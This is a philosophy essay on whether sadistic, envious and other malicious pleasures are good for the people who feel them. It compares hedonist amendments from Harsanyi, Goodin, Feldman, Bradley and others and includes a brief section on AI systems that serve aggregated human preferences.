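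*The Folk Concept of the Good Life*, by Kneer and Haybron, asked 283 participants to rate separately whether a person was happy, was doing well and was leading a good life. Each participant read about a good person and a bad one who were equally cheerful and satisfied. In one pair, the good person was a doctor and the bad one was a slave owner in the American South in the early 1800s. The other pairs involved a warrior and a businessman.

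Roughly three in four participants rated the bad person as being as happy as the good one and doing as well. But about two in three thought the bad person was leading a less good life. On average, wrongdoing lowered the ratings for a good life by about one standard deviation, and the other ratings by less than half of one. Kneer and Haybron conclude that by "a good life" people usually mean one that is good in every way that matters, including morally. If so, a philosopher who argues that sadists are badly off because they don't lead good lives is relying on an ambiguous phrase.

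Kneer and Haybron suggest that their results differ from the earlier ones because the earlier studies used crimes such as child abuse, which people may take as a sign of hidden distress however the character is described. Their own examples were wrongs that the wrongdoer's society accepted. This is plausible, and Law gives an example of how hard such assumptions can be to give up. The director of a documentary about women in hard-core pornography was certain that one of them could not enjoy her work. When he found no sign that she was unhappy or damaged, he began to wonder what the work was doing to her. But hidden distress doesn't easily explain why people in the earlier studies said the bad characters felt just as good as the good ones.

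Both teams asked about whole lives instead of single pleasures. The slave owner enjoys his family and his hobbies and gives his slaves little attention, so his pleasures are not malicious. The answers suggest that most people think someone can do great wrong and still have a life that goes well for them. Researchers could find out what people think about enjoying the suffering itself by describing Law's two sadists and asking which had the better day.

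## Leaving out pleasures that cause harm

A hedonist who cannot believe that a sadist gains anything by watching torture could exclude the sadist's pleasure by saying that pleasure is good for people except when it is harmful. But a pleasure can be harmful because of what it causes or because of what the person takes pleasure in, and it is hard to define harm without either giving up hedonism or arguing in a circle.

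### Two rules and three people

The amendment could be either of two rules:

- **The causal rule:** a pleasure does not count if getting it or having it causes harm.
- **The malice rule:** a pleasure does not count if it is pleasure in somebody else's harm.

A torturer's enjoyment breaks both rules, but three other cases show how the rules differ. A novelist is secretly delighted by a harsh review of a rival's book. A violinist wins the only vacancy in an orchestra and is thrilled to have the job, but sorry for the runner-up, who has worked towards it for ten years and is crushed. An addict enjoys a drug that is ruining his health, though he takes no pleasure in the damage.

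| | Causal rule | Malice rule |
|---|---|---|
| Novelist's secret delight | Counts | Does not count |
| Violinist's joy at winning | Does not count | Counts |
| Addict's enjoyment of the drug | Does not count | Counts |

The rules give different results for all three people, and the malice rule is closer to what most of us think. Hardly anyone believes that the violinist's joy is worthless to her. If it were, much ordinary happiness would be worthless too, since getting a job, prize or house usually disappoints someone else who wanted it.

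A defender of the causal rule might reply that the violinist's *pleasure* did no harm, because the runner-up would have been just as upset if the violinist had felt nothing. But the same is true of a torturer's pleasure if his victim never notices it. To exclude the torturer's pleasure, the rule has to cover harm done in getting a pleasure, and the violinist did that kind of harm by winning the audition.

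The causal rule also makes a person's well-being depend on events that may never affect them. Suppose the runner-up gets over his defeat and finds a better job in Vienna. The violinist never hears of him again, and feels exactly as she would have if he had been devastated. Under the causal rule, her joy was good for her only if he recovered. The rule also counts effects that appear much later. If a couple's happy first evening together leads to the birth of a great-grandchild who commits a murder a century later, the rule implies that the evening did the couple no good.

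The addict's case raises a different problem, because the rule penalises him twice for the same harm. Suppose a dose gives him 10 units of pleasure now and 14 units of pain later. Bentham would put the total at −4. If we leave out the pleasure because it causes harm, and still subtract the harm, the total is −14. The result is stranger when the harm is small. A glass of wine that gives someone 10 units of pleasure and a headache worth 1 unit of pain would be worth −1, so they ought to refuse it for their own sake. A hedonist can avoid this by applying the rule only to pleasures that harm others, but then the addict's pleasure counts, and the only objection to it is Bentham's, that the later pain outweighs it.

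### A person's well-being and the social total

Suppose the novelist gets 10 units of pleasure from the review. A hedonist could say that these units do him no good, or that they do him good but we should leave them out when we add up everyone's well-being.

Suppose a friend has a copy of the review and wants to send it to the novelist to cheer him up. If we leave his delight out of the social total only, sending it would still benefit him, though it may not be what she ought to do. If we leave his delight out of his well-being, sending it would not benefit him at all, however much he enjoyed it.

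Leaving a malicious pleasure out of the well-being of the person who feels it contradicts hedonism. A hedonist can leave it out of the social total without contradiction, but that does not answer the objection that hedonism implies malicious people are better off for such pleasures.

The best-known proposals for leaving things out are about the social total, and they deal with preferences instead of pleasures.

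### Harsanyi on goodwill and malice

The economist John Harsanyi was a utilitarian but not a hedonist. He thought people often care more about achieving something than about how they will feel afterwards. He said that when he gave a friend a present, his main purpose was to please the friend, not himself. So he proposed that utilitarians add up the satisfaction of people's preferences. His principle of "preference autonomy" is that what is good for a person ultimately depends only on what that person wants.

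People can want things by mistake, as when someone wants to eat a mushroom without knowing it is poisonous. Harsanyi therefore distinguished a person's *manifest* preferences, which their behaviour shows, from their *true* preferences, which they would have if they knew all the relevant facts, reasoned carefully and were in a good state of mind for choosing. His later paper *Utilities, Preferences, and Substantive Goods* discusses drug addiction under the heading of informed preferences.

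But a sadist may be well informed and calm. Harsanyi therefore said that we must leave all clearly antisocial preferences out of the social total, even a person's true preferences. His examples were sadism, envy, resentment and malice.

1. Utilitarians take other people's preferences into account out of goodwill and sympathy.
2. No amount of goodwill towards one person could oblige me to help that person hurt somebody else out of sheer malice.
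3. Therefore malicious preferences have no claim on us.

Harsanyi added that a malicious person still belongs to the moral community, though not with their whole personality. He excluded only the part that harbours the hostile feelings, so a sadist's hunger or toothache still matters as much as anyone else's.

By the principle of preference autonomy, a sadist who truly wants someone to suffer is still better off, at least in that respect, when that person suffers. Harsanyi claims only that the rest of us need not care about this gain.

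The second premise is convincing when someone asks for help torturing a person. But a utilitarian who counts every preference can also explain why I should refuse, because the victim's suffering matters far more than the sadist's satisfaction. To show that the satisfaction has no weight at all, Harsanyi needs a case where nobody else loses anything, and his argument is weaker there. The novelist's friend might be glad, out of goodwill, that he is having a nice evening, even if she wishes he were enjoying something else.

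Harsanyi's list is also broad. Suppose a woman whose house has been burgled wants the burglar to suffer because he deserves it. *Sadism and s-risks from first principles*, a forum post about risks of suffering on a vast scale, defines sadism as an intrinsic preference for more suffering, including suffering the sadist thinks is deserved. By that definition, her wish is sadistic if she wants the suffering for its own sake. Harsanyi might agree, since his list includes resentment. Many people would instead call her wish a proper response to the crime, and anyone defining "antisocial" would have to decide who is right. Harsanyi noted that the philosopher Leonard Nelson had proposed respecting only people's "legitimate" interests, but had offered no clear formal test for them. He said that a satisfactory theory of legitimate interests would be a major step forward, and left it for another occasion.

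Excluding these pleasures is also hard to reconcile with the idea that society should prefer whatever everybody prefers. Suppose two envious neighbours could both lose their gardens. Each would lose 5 units of satisfaction from their own garden and gain 8 from the other's loss.

| | Own garden | Neighbour's loss | With envy counted | With envy left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First neighbour | −5 | +8 | +3 | −5 |
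| Second neighbour | −5 | +8 | +3 | −5 |

Both would rather lose their gardens, but if we leave out their envy, we have to say that losing them would make things worse by 10 units. Harsanyi could reply that unanimity matters only after we remove antisocial preferences. That view is reasonable, but it means overruling two people about an outcome that both want and that affects nobody else.

### Goodin's filters

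*Laundering preferences* (Goodin, 2010) begins with a starving person who is also a sadist. If we consider only how much satisfaction people get, we cannot distinguish between this person's satisfaction in eating a meal and his satisfaction in indulging his sadism.

Political philosophers usually deal with nasty preferences by giving people rights, which rule out certain outcomes however many people want them. Goodin calls this an output filter. An input filter works earlier, by excluding certain preferences from the count. Suppose a town council is deciding whether to humiliate a prisoner in the market square. With an output filter, the council might find that the townspeople's enjoyment outweighs the prisoner's distress, but the law would still forbid the spectacle. With an input filter, the council would not consider that enjoyment at all.

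Goodin prefers input filters because he thinks the council insults the prisoner as soon as it counts a degrading preference, even if it then protects him. This helps explain Law's observation that people find it repugnant to count even one sadistic spectator's pleasure. A victim who learned that the authorities had stopped the torture because 1,000 units of pain outweighed 200 units of pleasure would have good reason to feel insulted.

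Goodin uses "laundering preferences" to mean ignoring the dirty ones. He wants to justify this without using a standard from outside people's own preferences, and several of his reasons apply to malice.

One argument for leaving out these pleasures is that people might agree to ignore each other's meddlesome preferences. For example, I would give up my wish to see you fail if you gave up your wish to see me fail. This would appeal to most people, but not to a bully who is strong enough to have nothing to fear.

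Another reason to leave out such pleasures is that people have preferences about their own preferences. A man who is ashamed of his spite wishes he did not feel it, so we respect his wishes by ignoring it. This argument applies even better to an addict who keeps trying to quit, but it does not apply to a sadist who is content to be one.

Goodin's most ingenious reason is that sadists need their victims to have dignity. He says a sadist gets more satisfaction from kicking a man than from kicking a dog only because society recognises that the man has greater dignity. If public policy let the sadist treat people like dogs, the extra satisfaction would disappear. Goodin concludes that the sadist's own preferences imply that public policy should respect people's dignity. But the sadist also wants to violate that dignity, so he would do best in a society that respected almost everyone and made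 an exception for his victims. Goodin's reason also does not cover someone who simply likes to see creatures in pain.

Goodin takes his last reason from Harsanyi, who argues that we count people's preferences out of sympathy, and that sympathy cannot require us to help sadists. But Goodin admits that we may want to exclude more preferences than these reasons allow, and that we would then have to rely on ideals that do not come from what people want.

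That admission is close to the main objection to both proposals, that they bring in a moral standard from outside. A malicious wish can be as strong, well informed and carefully considered as a kind one. If we ignore it because it is hostile, we are relying on a view about how people ought to regard each other. Harsanyi has a partial answer, since he thinks sympathy also gives other preferences their claim on us. But sympathy can at most explain what we owe the sadist, and it gives a hedonist no reason to deny that the pleasure was good for the sadist.

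### Machines that serve human preferences

Some writers on artificial intelligence have taken up Harsanyi's question. According to *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), a traditional view is that AI systems should serve the combined preferences of all human beings, and technical writers often defend it with a theorem of Harsanyi's about adding up individual utilities. Russell (2019), in *Human Compatible*, proposes machines whose only purpose is to realise human preferences. In his example, Alice's utility is her own well-being plus a "caring factor" times Bob's well-being. If the factor is negative, Alice is happier when Bob is worse off, which Russell calls negative altruism. If the factor is −2 and Bob is indifferent to Alice, their utilities add up to Alice's well-being minus Bob's, so a machine that maximised the sum would try to make Bob miserable. Russell agrees with Harsanyi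 that such preferences should be ignored, and says it seems reasonable for designers to put "a (cautious) thumb on the scales of justice". In *Provably Beneficial AI* (2019), a set of slides, his advice is to "zero out" these preferences.

Russell thinks pride and envy are harder to deal with than sadism. They are much more common, and mathematically they work in roughly the same way, because an envious person gains when the person they envy loses. But a machine may be unable to distinguish someone who cares a lot about Bob and also envies him from someone who cares a little and feels no envy. Russell adds that pride and envy may be essential to self-esteem. He is tempted by the idea of using machines to make people less sadistic, proud and envious, but he advises "extreme caution".

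Russell doesn't think designers should tell machines to maximise pleasure instead. He cites Stuart Armstrong's warning that such machines might "entomb everyone in concrete coffins on heroin drips". In *Positive Alignment*, Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues (2026) argue that AI should help people flourish, which they take to include health, meaning, character and close relationships as well as pleasure. They reject the view that AI should satisfy people's preferences whether or not those preferences are appropriate. But they also worry about paternalism, and want users and communities to decide which goals an AI system should pursue.

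### Harm as lost pleasure

A hedonist who adopts the causal rule needs to say what harm is. The obvious answer is pain or lost pleasure. To keep the examples simple, we can consider only lost pleasure.

If *any* lost pleasure is a harm, the rule is not circular, because we can tell whether someone has lost pleasure without deciding which pleasures count. But suppose a police officer stops a torturer and enjoys doing it. The officer has deprived the torturer of pleasure, so the causal rule excludes the officer's pleasure as well as the torturer's. The malice rule has a similar problem with a victim who is delighted that the torturer's pleasure has ended.

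The natural solution is to say that losing a pleasure is a harm only if the pleasure was one that counts. Before the torture, the victim was enjoying a quiet evening and harming nobody, so that pleasure counts. The torturer's pleasure destroys it and therefore does not count. The officer's pleasure destroys only the torturer's, so it does no harm, and it counts. These are the verdicts we wanted. But we have now defined a pleasure that counts in terms of pleasures that count:

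*A pleasure counts if, and only if, it destroys no pleasure that counts.*

This is circular in form, like defining a good pleasure as one that leads to more good pleasure. Whether it gives an answer depends on who spoils whose pleasure.

For example, suppose some musicians live in the same building and enjoy practising in the evening. Each musician's noise takes away some, but not all, of a neighbour's pleasure in practising.

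| Who spoils whose pleasure | Consistent answers |
|---|---|
| Ann spoils Ben's, Ben spoils Cal's, and Cal spoils nobody's | One: Ann's and Cal's count, and Ben's does not |
| Ann and Ben spoil each other's | Two: only Ann's counts, or only Ben's counts |
| Ann spoils Ben's, Ben spoils Cal's, and Cal spoils Ann's | None |

We can start with Cal, who disturbs nobody, so Cal's pleasure counts. That means Ben's does not, which in turn means Ann's does. The officer, the torturer and the victim form the same kind of chain.

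When Ann and Ben disturb each other, their pleasures cannot both count, because each would then be destroying a pleasure that counts. They also cannot both fail to count, because neither would then be doing any harm, and so both would count. So exactly one of them counts, but the definition doesn't determine which.

In the ring of three, if Ann's pleasure counts, then Cal's does not, because Cal spoils Ann's. Ben spoils only Cal's, so Ben's counts. But Ann spoils Ben's, so Ann's does not count, which is a contradiction. If we start instead by supposing that Ann's pleasure does not count, the same reasoning shows that it does. In larger rings, pleasures that count must alternate with pleasures that do not, so there are two consistent answers if the number of people is even and none if it is odd.

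Even in a chain, the single answer can be absurd. Suppose Dee moves into the flat below Cal, and Cal's playing spoils some of her pleasure in the piano. Dee's pleasure counts, so Cal's no longer does. That means Ben's now counts and Ann's does not. Ann enjoys her playing as much as she did last week, and it annoys Ben just as much. But it has stopped being good for her because someone she has never met has moved in three floors below.

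### Pleasures that count in part

A hedonist could get rid of the rings with no answer by letting pleasures count in part. If each person spoils only one other person's pleasure, we could use this formula:

weight of a pleasure = 1 − d × (weight of the pleasure it spoils)

A pleasure that spoils nothing has a weight of 1. The number d, between 0 and 1, sets how much weight a pleasure loses by spoiling another pleasure of weight 1. The results below use d = 0.9.

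| Pleasure | Weight |
|---|---|
| Victim's quiet evening | 1 |
| Torturer's | 0.1 |
| Police officer's | 0.91 |
| Ann's and Ben's, when they disturb each other | about 0.53 each |
| Ann's, Ben's and Cal's, in the ring of three | about 0.53 each |

As long as d is below 1, there is exactly one answer. If we start with a guess and go round a ring applying the formula, the guess matters less at each step and in the end makes no difference.

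So the circularity is not fatal in itself, but there is still a problem with what the formula measures. Suppose the runner-up used to love playing the violin, and losing the audition spoils that for him. If his pleasure harmed nobody, it has a weight of 1, so the winner's joy has a weight of 0.1, the same as the torturer's. The formula reflects only the fact that one pleasure reduced another, so it cannot distinguish an innocent winner from a sadist. Setting d to 0.9 also wouldn't persuade anyone who was unsure whether the torturer's pleasure was good for the torturer.

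### Weighing the harm against the good

A hedonist might instead count all the pleasure and pain a person causes to others, and leave out the person's own pleasure only if the harm is greater than the good. This isn't circular either. If the officer deprives the torturer of 10 units of pleasure but saves the victim from 100 units of pain, the officer has done more good than harm, so the officer's pleasure counts.

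But if enough spectators enjoy the torture, this method favours the torturer, whose pleasure the hedonist wanted to exclude. Suppose that the torture causes the victim 1,000 units of pain and gives 600 spectators 2 units of pleasure each. The spectators gain 1,200 units, which is 200 more than the victim loses, so the torturer's own pleasure counts. An officer who stops the torture causes a net loss of at least 200 units, so the officer's satisfaction does not count.

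If the hedonist left out the spectators' pleasure because it is malicious, the hedonist would be using the malice rule to decide which losses and gains matter before applying the causal rule.

### Harm as a violation of rights

Instead of measuring harm by pleasure, someone could say that a pleasure does not count if getting it violates somebody's rights. This handles several cases well. The torturer's pleasure does not count because he violates his victim's rights. The officer who stops him does no wrong, because the torturer had no right to continue. The violinist's joy counts, because the runner-up had no right to the job.

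The rights would need a basis that doesn't refer to the pleasures that count. If people have a right only to pleasures that count, the definition is circular again. Goodin points out a similar circle in a common defence of rights. Mill held that society should not punish actions in a private sphere, where they don't affect other people's interests, but he meant only interests that ought to be considered rights. Goodin says we then cannot justify rights by saying they protect this sphere, because we have used rights to define it.

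Suppose we do have an independent theory of rights. It can explain why a burglar should not drink a stolen bottle of wine, but it is much harder to see how it could explain why the wine does the burglar no good. If the owner had drunk the same wine with the same pleasure, we would have said that it made the owner's evening better. A hedonist who treats the two cases differently can still say that only pleasure has final value for a person, but can no longer say that all pleasures have it. The test that separates the good pleasures from the rest also has nothing to do with pleasure.

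Another independent standard defines harm as a setback to a person's interests or preferences. Liberty Fund (2024) discusses the secret violation of a patient in a coma. If harm is pain or lost pleasure, and the patient never feels the violation or learns of it, nobody has been harmed. The causal rule then gives no reason to exclude the intruder's pleasure. If harm is a setback to the patient's interests, or to what the patient would have wanted, we can say the intruder did serious harm.

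This standard is even harder for a hedonist to accept than rights. An action can violate someone's rights without making their life worse, so a hedonist can believe in rights. But if the intruder made the patient's life worse without affecting the patient's pleasures or pains, then something other than pleasure and pain matters to well-being, and hedonism is false whatever we say about the intruder.

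The novelist's delight is harmless by all these tests. He deprived his rival of no pleasure, caused no pain, violated no rights and set back no interests, because the reviewer had done the damage before the novelist opened the newspaper. To discount his delight, a hedonist has to look at what he is delighted by.

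## Grading pleasures by what they are taken in

The novelist's delight bothers people because its object is another writer's misery. Some philosophers therefore think that the value of a pleasure depends on whether its object deserves to be enjoyed.

This way of grading works only for pleasures that have objects. Fred Feldman's attitudinal pleasures always do, because each consists in being pleased that something is so. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Feldman thinks that feeling is not essential to pleasure. Mason (2007), in *The Nature of Pleasure*, finds this implausible and suggests that Feldman could say the attitude has a feel. The pleasures would still have objects, so this change would not affect the grading.

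Even if all pleasures have objects, their value may not depend on those objects. Massin, in *On pleasures*, defines a pleasure as a mental episode that is about something and has final value for the person who has it. His examples of things people enjoy include offering a gift and torturing a cat, and by his definition both pleasures are good for the people who have them. Grading pleasures by their objects therefore requires a further argument that the object affects a pleasure's value.

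### Feldman's multiplier

In Feldman's simplest theory, the value of an attitudinal pleasure depends only on its amount. His variants of the theory adjust this amount. In one, being pleased that people like you is worth more if they really do. In another, Desert-Adjusted Intrinsic Attitudinal Hedonism, the adjustment depends on pleasure-worthiness, which is how much an object deserves to have pleasure taken in it.

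Feldman wants to show that a hedonist could hold the desert-adjusted theory, and that with suitable assumptions about pleasure-worthiness it agrees with our "firm and unshakeable pre-analytic assessments" of people's lives. As Law points out, Feldman doesn't argue for the theory itself. He suspects that critics who look down on a life like Porky's are projecting their own tastes onto the person living it.

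We can write the desert-adjusted theory as a formula:

value of a pleasure = intensity × duration × pleasure-worthiness of its object

Suppose a music lover gets 100 units of pleasure from a season of concerts, Porky gets 400 from his pigsty, and a sadist gets 100 from watching torture. The table first uses multipliers between 0 and 1, then allows negative ones.

| | Amount | Multiplier from 0 to 1 | Value | Negative multipliers allowed | Value |
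|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Music lover | 100 | 1 | 100 | 1 | 100 |
| Porky | 400 | 0.1 | 40 | 0.1 | 40 |
| Sadist | 100 | 0 | 0 | −1 | −100 |

Porky has the most pleasure but gains less from it than the music lover. This answers the weak objection, that base pleasures are worth less than better ones of the same size. But with a multiplier of 0.1, Porky still catches up with the music lover once he has had 1,000 units of pleasure, and he can go on to gain more. To keep him behind however long he lives, we would have to set his multiplier at 0, and then his pleasures would do him no good.

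A multiplier of −1 makes the sadist worse off the more he enjoys himself. A pill that doubled his delight would lower his well-being by another 100 units, and a pill that replaced it with boredom would raise it by 100. His delight would also be as bad for him as 100 units of toothache, so if the torture were going to happen anyway, someone who cared only about his well-being should be indifferent between letting him watch it and giving him the toothache. That is very hard to believe, even for someone who thinks his delight is worthless.

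The formula works well for the cases that caused trouble for rules about harm. The violinist's joy at winning the audition counts in full, because a job in an orchestra is worth being pleased about. The man who loves driving fast through villages enjoys the speed, not the danger to others, so his pleasure can also count in full, even though it is wrong to drive like that. The novelist's delight counts for little or nothing.

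### What exactly is the novelist enjoying?

The novelist may be pleased that his rival is unhappy, that the reviewer is witty, or that his own book will now look better. These objects deserve different amounts of pleasure. If 6 of his 10 units are pleasure in the rival's unhappiness, which has a multiplier of 0, and 4 are pleasure in the reviewer's wit, which has a multiplier of 1, the evening is worth 4 units to him. The theory can allow for a mixture like this, but he probably couldn't say how his pleasure divides, and nobody else is better placed to know.

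Some objects may have no definite worth. Suppose a woman is delighted that her football team has won. Fans of the other team would have been just as delighted by the opposite result, and it isn't obvious how much pleasure either result deserves. If nothing settles where her multiplier falls between 0.2 and 0.9, her 100 units of pleasure are worth somewhere between 20 and 90. There is then no settled answer to whether she had a better afternoon than a neighbour who got 50 units from something that plainly deserved it, whereas a quantitative hedonist can say that she did because she had more pleasure.

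A defender of grading might accept this, since many lives are hard to compare anyway. Or the defender might give every object a multiplier of 1 unless it is positively bad. The football fan's pleasure then counts in full. But unless broken crockery is bad in itself, so does the delight of Moore's drunkard, which is again worth as much to him as the playgoer's pleasure in *King Lear* is to the playgoer.

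### Is a graded theory still hedonism?

Feldman thinks all his variants deserve to be called hedonism, because they still count only pleasures and pains as good or bad in themselves. If every multiplier is above 0, the theory is consistent with the three theses that define hedonism, as Mill's theory can be. A zero or negative multiplier contradicts the thesis that all pleasures have final value for the people who have them.

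Even with positive multipliers, the theory loses much of what made hedonism distinctive. Hedonists thought that only more pleasure or less pain could make a life better. On Feldman's formula, a life can also be better because its pleasures have worthier objects, even if they are no greater. With suitable multipliers, the formula can match the verdict of Moore, a fierce critic of hedonism, on almost any life that contains some pleasure.

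In *Reviving Hedonism*, Fanciullo (2020) develops a similar theory, "objective hedonism", and concedes that it isn't entirely faithful to the principle that enjoyment is the good. He calls a theory hybrid if how much something contributes to well-being depends partly on a further property. By that definition, a theory that grades pleasures by the worth of their objects is a hybrid.

Fanciullo prefers what he calls reliabilist hedonism, which doesn't consider what a pleasure is taken in. It explains our intuitions about what is good for us as tracking what has reliably led us to enjoyment. This is more faithful to hedonism, but it gives less support to a critic of malicious pleasures. A sadist who has reliably enjoyed cruelty for thirty years could have the intuition that cruelty is good for him, and on this theory that intuition would be working as it should.

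Derek Parfit suggested that hedonists had seen half of the truth. Perhaps pleasure has little or no value without a worthwhile object, and a worthwhile activity has little or no value if nobody enjoys it, but the two together are very good for a person. Hurka (2019), in *On ‘Hybrid’ Theories of Personal Good*, replies that this gives hedonists too much credit. If you enjoy a piece of chocolate while reading poetry you don't enjoy, you have a pleasure and a worthwhile activity, but you don't have the special good that Parfit described, because that requires enjoying the poetry.

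Hurka concludes that the pleasure adds this extra value because it fits its object, not because it is a pleasure. Whether it fits doesn't depend on any further attitude, such as being pleased that you enjoy poetry. Pains can fit their objects too, as when someone is pained by an innocent person's suffering. If fitting attitudes are good because they fit, compassionate pain should also be good in that respect, which a hedonist would not expect of a pain.

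Feldman could answer that pleasure-worthiness has no value by itself and only changes how much a pleasure is worth. This answer is consistent, but it does not explain why the fit between an attitude and its object should matter only when the attitude is pleasant.

### A life that is bad only if it isn't

Feldman's truth-adjusted theory is attractive because many people think it better to enjoy having climbed a mountain than to enjoy the false belief that you climbed one. But Bradley (2007), in *A paradox for some theories of welfare*, shows that the theory leads to a contradiction when someone is pleased that his life is going badly.

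Bradley supposes that a pleasure of intensity 10 is worth 20 if its object is true and 10 if it is false. A man called Epimenides has one pain, worth −15, and one pleasure of intensity 10, which he takes in the thought that his life is bad on the whole. If the thought is true, his pleasure is worth 20 and his life totals +5, which makes his life good and the thought false. If the thought is false, his pleasure is worth 10 and his life totals −5, which makes his life bad and the thought true.

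The contradiction doesn't depend on these particular numbers. The table also includes a version in which true pleasures count in full and false ones count for a tenth of their value, and a version of Bradley's case with a milder pain.

| | Pain | Pleasure if true | Pleasure if false | Total if true | Total if false |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley's figures | 15 | 20 | 10 | +5 | −5 |
| False pleasures count at a tenth | 5 | 10 | 1 | +5 | −4 |
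| Bradley's figures with a milder pain | 8 | 20 | 10 | +12 | +2 |

With the milder pain, there is a consistent answer. The life is good whether we count the pleasure as true or false, so the thought that the life is bad is false, and the total is +2. The contradiction arises when the pain is large enough to outweigh the pleasure if the pleasure is false, but not if it is true. Quantitative hedonism avoids the contradiction because it gives the pleasure the same value either way.

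One reply is to adjust a pleasure's value for the worth of its object as well as its truth. If a bad life never deserves pleasure, Epimenides' pleasure is worth nothing, and his life totals −15 with no contradiction. Bradley doubts that bad lives are always unworthy of pleasure. He imagines Jeff, a man who has done terrible things and has an intermittent sense of justice. When Jeff thinks about what he has done, he may want his life to go badly, and we may think better of him for it. Bradley says the same about being pleased that one's life is going badly, so a defender of this reply needs an account of worth that rules out such pleasures.

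Another reply is that pleasures about one's own pleasures don't count. But an ex-smoker may be pleased that she no longer enjoys smoking, and Bradley sees no principled reason for a hedonist to deny that this pleasure is good for her.

Excluding thoughts about one's whole life doesn't help either. Bradley shows this with an example about desires, which is easy to adapt to pleasures. Suppose someone lives for two days and has 15 units of pain on each. On Tuesday he takes pleasure of intensity 10 in the thought that Wednesday will go badly, and on Wednesday he takes the same pleasure in the thought that Tuesday went well. If Wednesday goes badly, Tuesday's pleasure is true, so Tuesday totals +5. That makes Wednesday's pleasure true as well, so Wednesday also totals +5 and doesn't go badly. If Wednesday doesn't go badly, both pleasures are false, so Wednesday totals −5 and does go badly.

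The puzzle resembles the liar paradox, which comes from sentences such as "This sentence is false". Bradley argues that this is no reason to leave the puzzle to logicians, because the liar sentence is plainly defective in some way, whereas there is nothing odd about the thought that one's life is going badly. That thought causes trouble only if we assume that the truth-adjusted theory is correct.

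Bradley shows that similar paradoxes affect theories on which getting what you want, or having true beliefs, makes you better off. In *A new paradox for well-being subjectivism*, Davies (2023) argues that theories based on people's own judgments about what is good for them escape these paradoxes but face a new one.

Bradley's argument is a good reason not to adjust a pleasure's value for the truth of its object, but it doesn't count against adjusting only for the object's worth. If the multiplier for "my life is going badly" is the same whether or not the thought is true, Epimenides' life has a single total value.

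### Putting the object first

Aristotle grades pleasures by the activities they belong to, and uses the good person as the standard for judging them. This works only if we can recognise a good person without first knowing which pleasures are good, which is difficult because Aristotle thinks a just person must *enjoy* acting justly. He must therefore be able to say which acts are just without mentioning who enjoys them. Otherwise his test is circular, as Mill's would be if he chose his judges because they already preferred the higher pleasures.

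Robert Adams holds that a good life is one "characterized by enjoyment of the excellent". Law describes this as almost a mirror image of Feldman's desert-adjusted theory. Feldman holds that the good is enjoyment, whose object has to deserve to be enjoyed, while Adams holds that it is excellent activity, which the person has to enjoy.

Law tests Adams's view with the case of Smith, who enjoys throwing a ball of paper into a bin. If only enjoyment of the excellent contributes to well-being, Smith gains nothing, but it seems obvious that he gains a little.

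Adams might answer that Smith was enjoying his good aim and working muscles, since he thinks physical pleasure is normally an enjoyment of healthy life, which is itself an excellence. But a sadist watching torture may also be enjoying his sharp eyesight and undivided attention. To exclude the sadist, Adams has to say that the sadist is enjoying the victim's pain and not his own healthy faculties, and it is hard to see why Smith's case should be described so much more generously. Adams can insist that pain is a bad thing to enjoy and a good throw isn't. But then Smith's trivial pleasure counts because it isn't bad, which is a much weaker condition than excellence.

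Adams also says that pleasure in other people's misfortunes diminishes the excellence of our lives. A hedonist can agree, because a life can be less excellent without being worse for the person living it. A life devoted to sunbathing may be an example.

In *No, It Isn't*, Playford (2018) replies to Law's argument about the two sadists. Playford thinks it is a mistake to judge a pleasure apart from what produces it. People ought to feel pleasure in good things, so when someone enjoys giving to charity, the capacity for pleasure is working as it should. When someone enjoys torture, that capacity is malfunctioning because it is responding to the wrong sort of thing. The malfunction is bad in addition to the act. Similarly, Playford thinks it may be right to kill a badly injured animal but wrong to enjoy killing it.

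For further support, Playford cites experiments in which rats could stimulate the pleasure centres of their own brains by pressing a lever. Some pressed it up to 7,000 times an hour. They ignored food when hungry, and mothers abandoned their newborn pups. Playford thinks a human life like this would be bad however pleasant it was, because the pleasure would no longer guide the person towards anything good. But the rats would have starved if nobody had unhooked them, which is reason enough to pity them. Their frantic pressing is also better evidence of a strong urge than of great pleasure.

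The main difficulty is that a malfunction can be good for the person who has it. Suppose a man's sense of taste goes wrong, so that plain bread tastes like honey cake to him. He misperceives the bread, but if his health doesn't suffer, he seems better off when he eats it. Playford could say that the sadist's case is different because torture is evil and bread isn't. But this explanation relies on the evil of the torture, not on the malfunction, and we still need a reason to think that this evil makes the sadist's pleasure bad *for the sadist*.

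Szutta and colleagues, who also treat bad pleasures as errors, compare pleasure to the pain that alerts us to a broken leg. They conclude that pleasure is mainly an instrumental good and so cannot be the only intrinsic one. But a useful signal can also be worth having for itself. The pleasure of seeing an old friend may show you how much you value the friend, and it is also a nice way to feel.

### Good things and things worth enjoying

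All these views need a way to tell which objects deserve pleasure. The obvious proposal is that good things deserve it and bad things don't. Some philosophers also hold that being good just consists in deserving pleasure or some other favourable attitude. Hurka mentions a view of this kind, on which an activity is attractive simply because positive attitudes fit it.

Each claim is reasonable by itself, but together they are circular. Someone who holds both will say that torture doesn't deserve pleasure because it is bad, and that it is bad because it doesn't deserve pleasure. A sadist can use the same two claims to say that torture deserves pleasure because it is good, and is good because it deserves pleasure. Neither gives the other a reason to change their mind.

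We can break the circle by taking either goodness or deserving pleasure as basic. If we start with what deserves pleasure, we can define goodness in terms of it, but we still need a way to show the sadist that torture doesn't deserve pleasure. If we start with goodness, we need to say which things are good without mentioning whether they deserve pleasure.

A hedonist who tries to start with goodness runs into another problem. Suppose only pleasures are good in themselves, and a pleasure is good only if its object is good in itself. A boy enjoys a piece of music. The music isn't a pleasure, so it isn't good in itself, and the boy's pleasure in it isn't good either. His mother is pleased that he is enjoying himself. The object of her pleasure is a pleasure, but it isn't a good one, so hers isn't good either. The same goes for a grandfather who is pleased that the mother is pleased. As long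 as a series of pleasures begins with something other than a pleasure, none of the pleasures in it is good.

Two lovers might each be pleased only that the other is pleased. The theory is then consistent with both pleasures being good and with neither being good. To conclude that any pleasure is good, the hedonist has to count some pleasures as good whatever their objects.

### Hurka's starting points

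Hurka (2001), in *Virtue, vice and value*, gives a recursive account of which attitudes are good. Earlier philosophers who accepted an account of this kind include Moore and Franz Brentano. In a simplified form, it starts from two claims:

- Pleasure is good.
- Pain is evil.

It then adds four claims about attitudes to good and evil things.

| | Pleasure in it is | Pain at it is |
|---|---|---|
| Something good | Good | Evil |
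| Something evil | Evil | Good |

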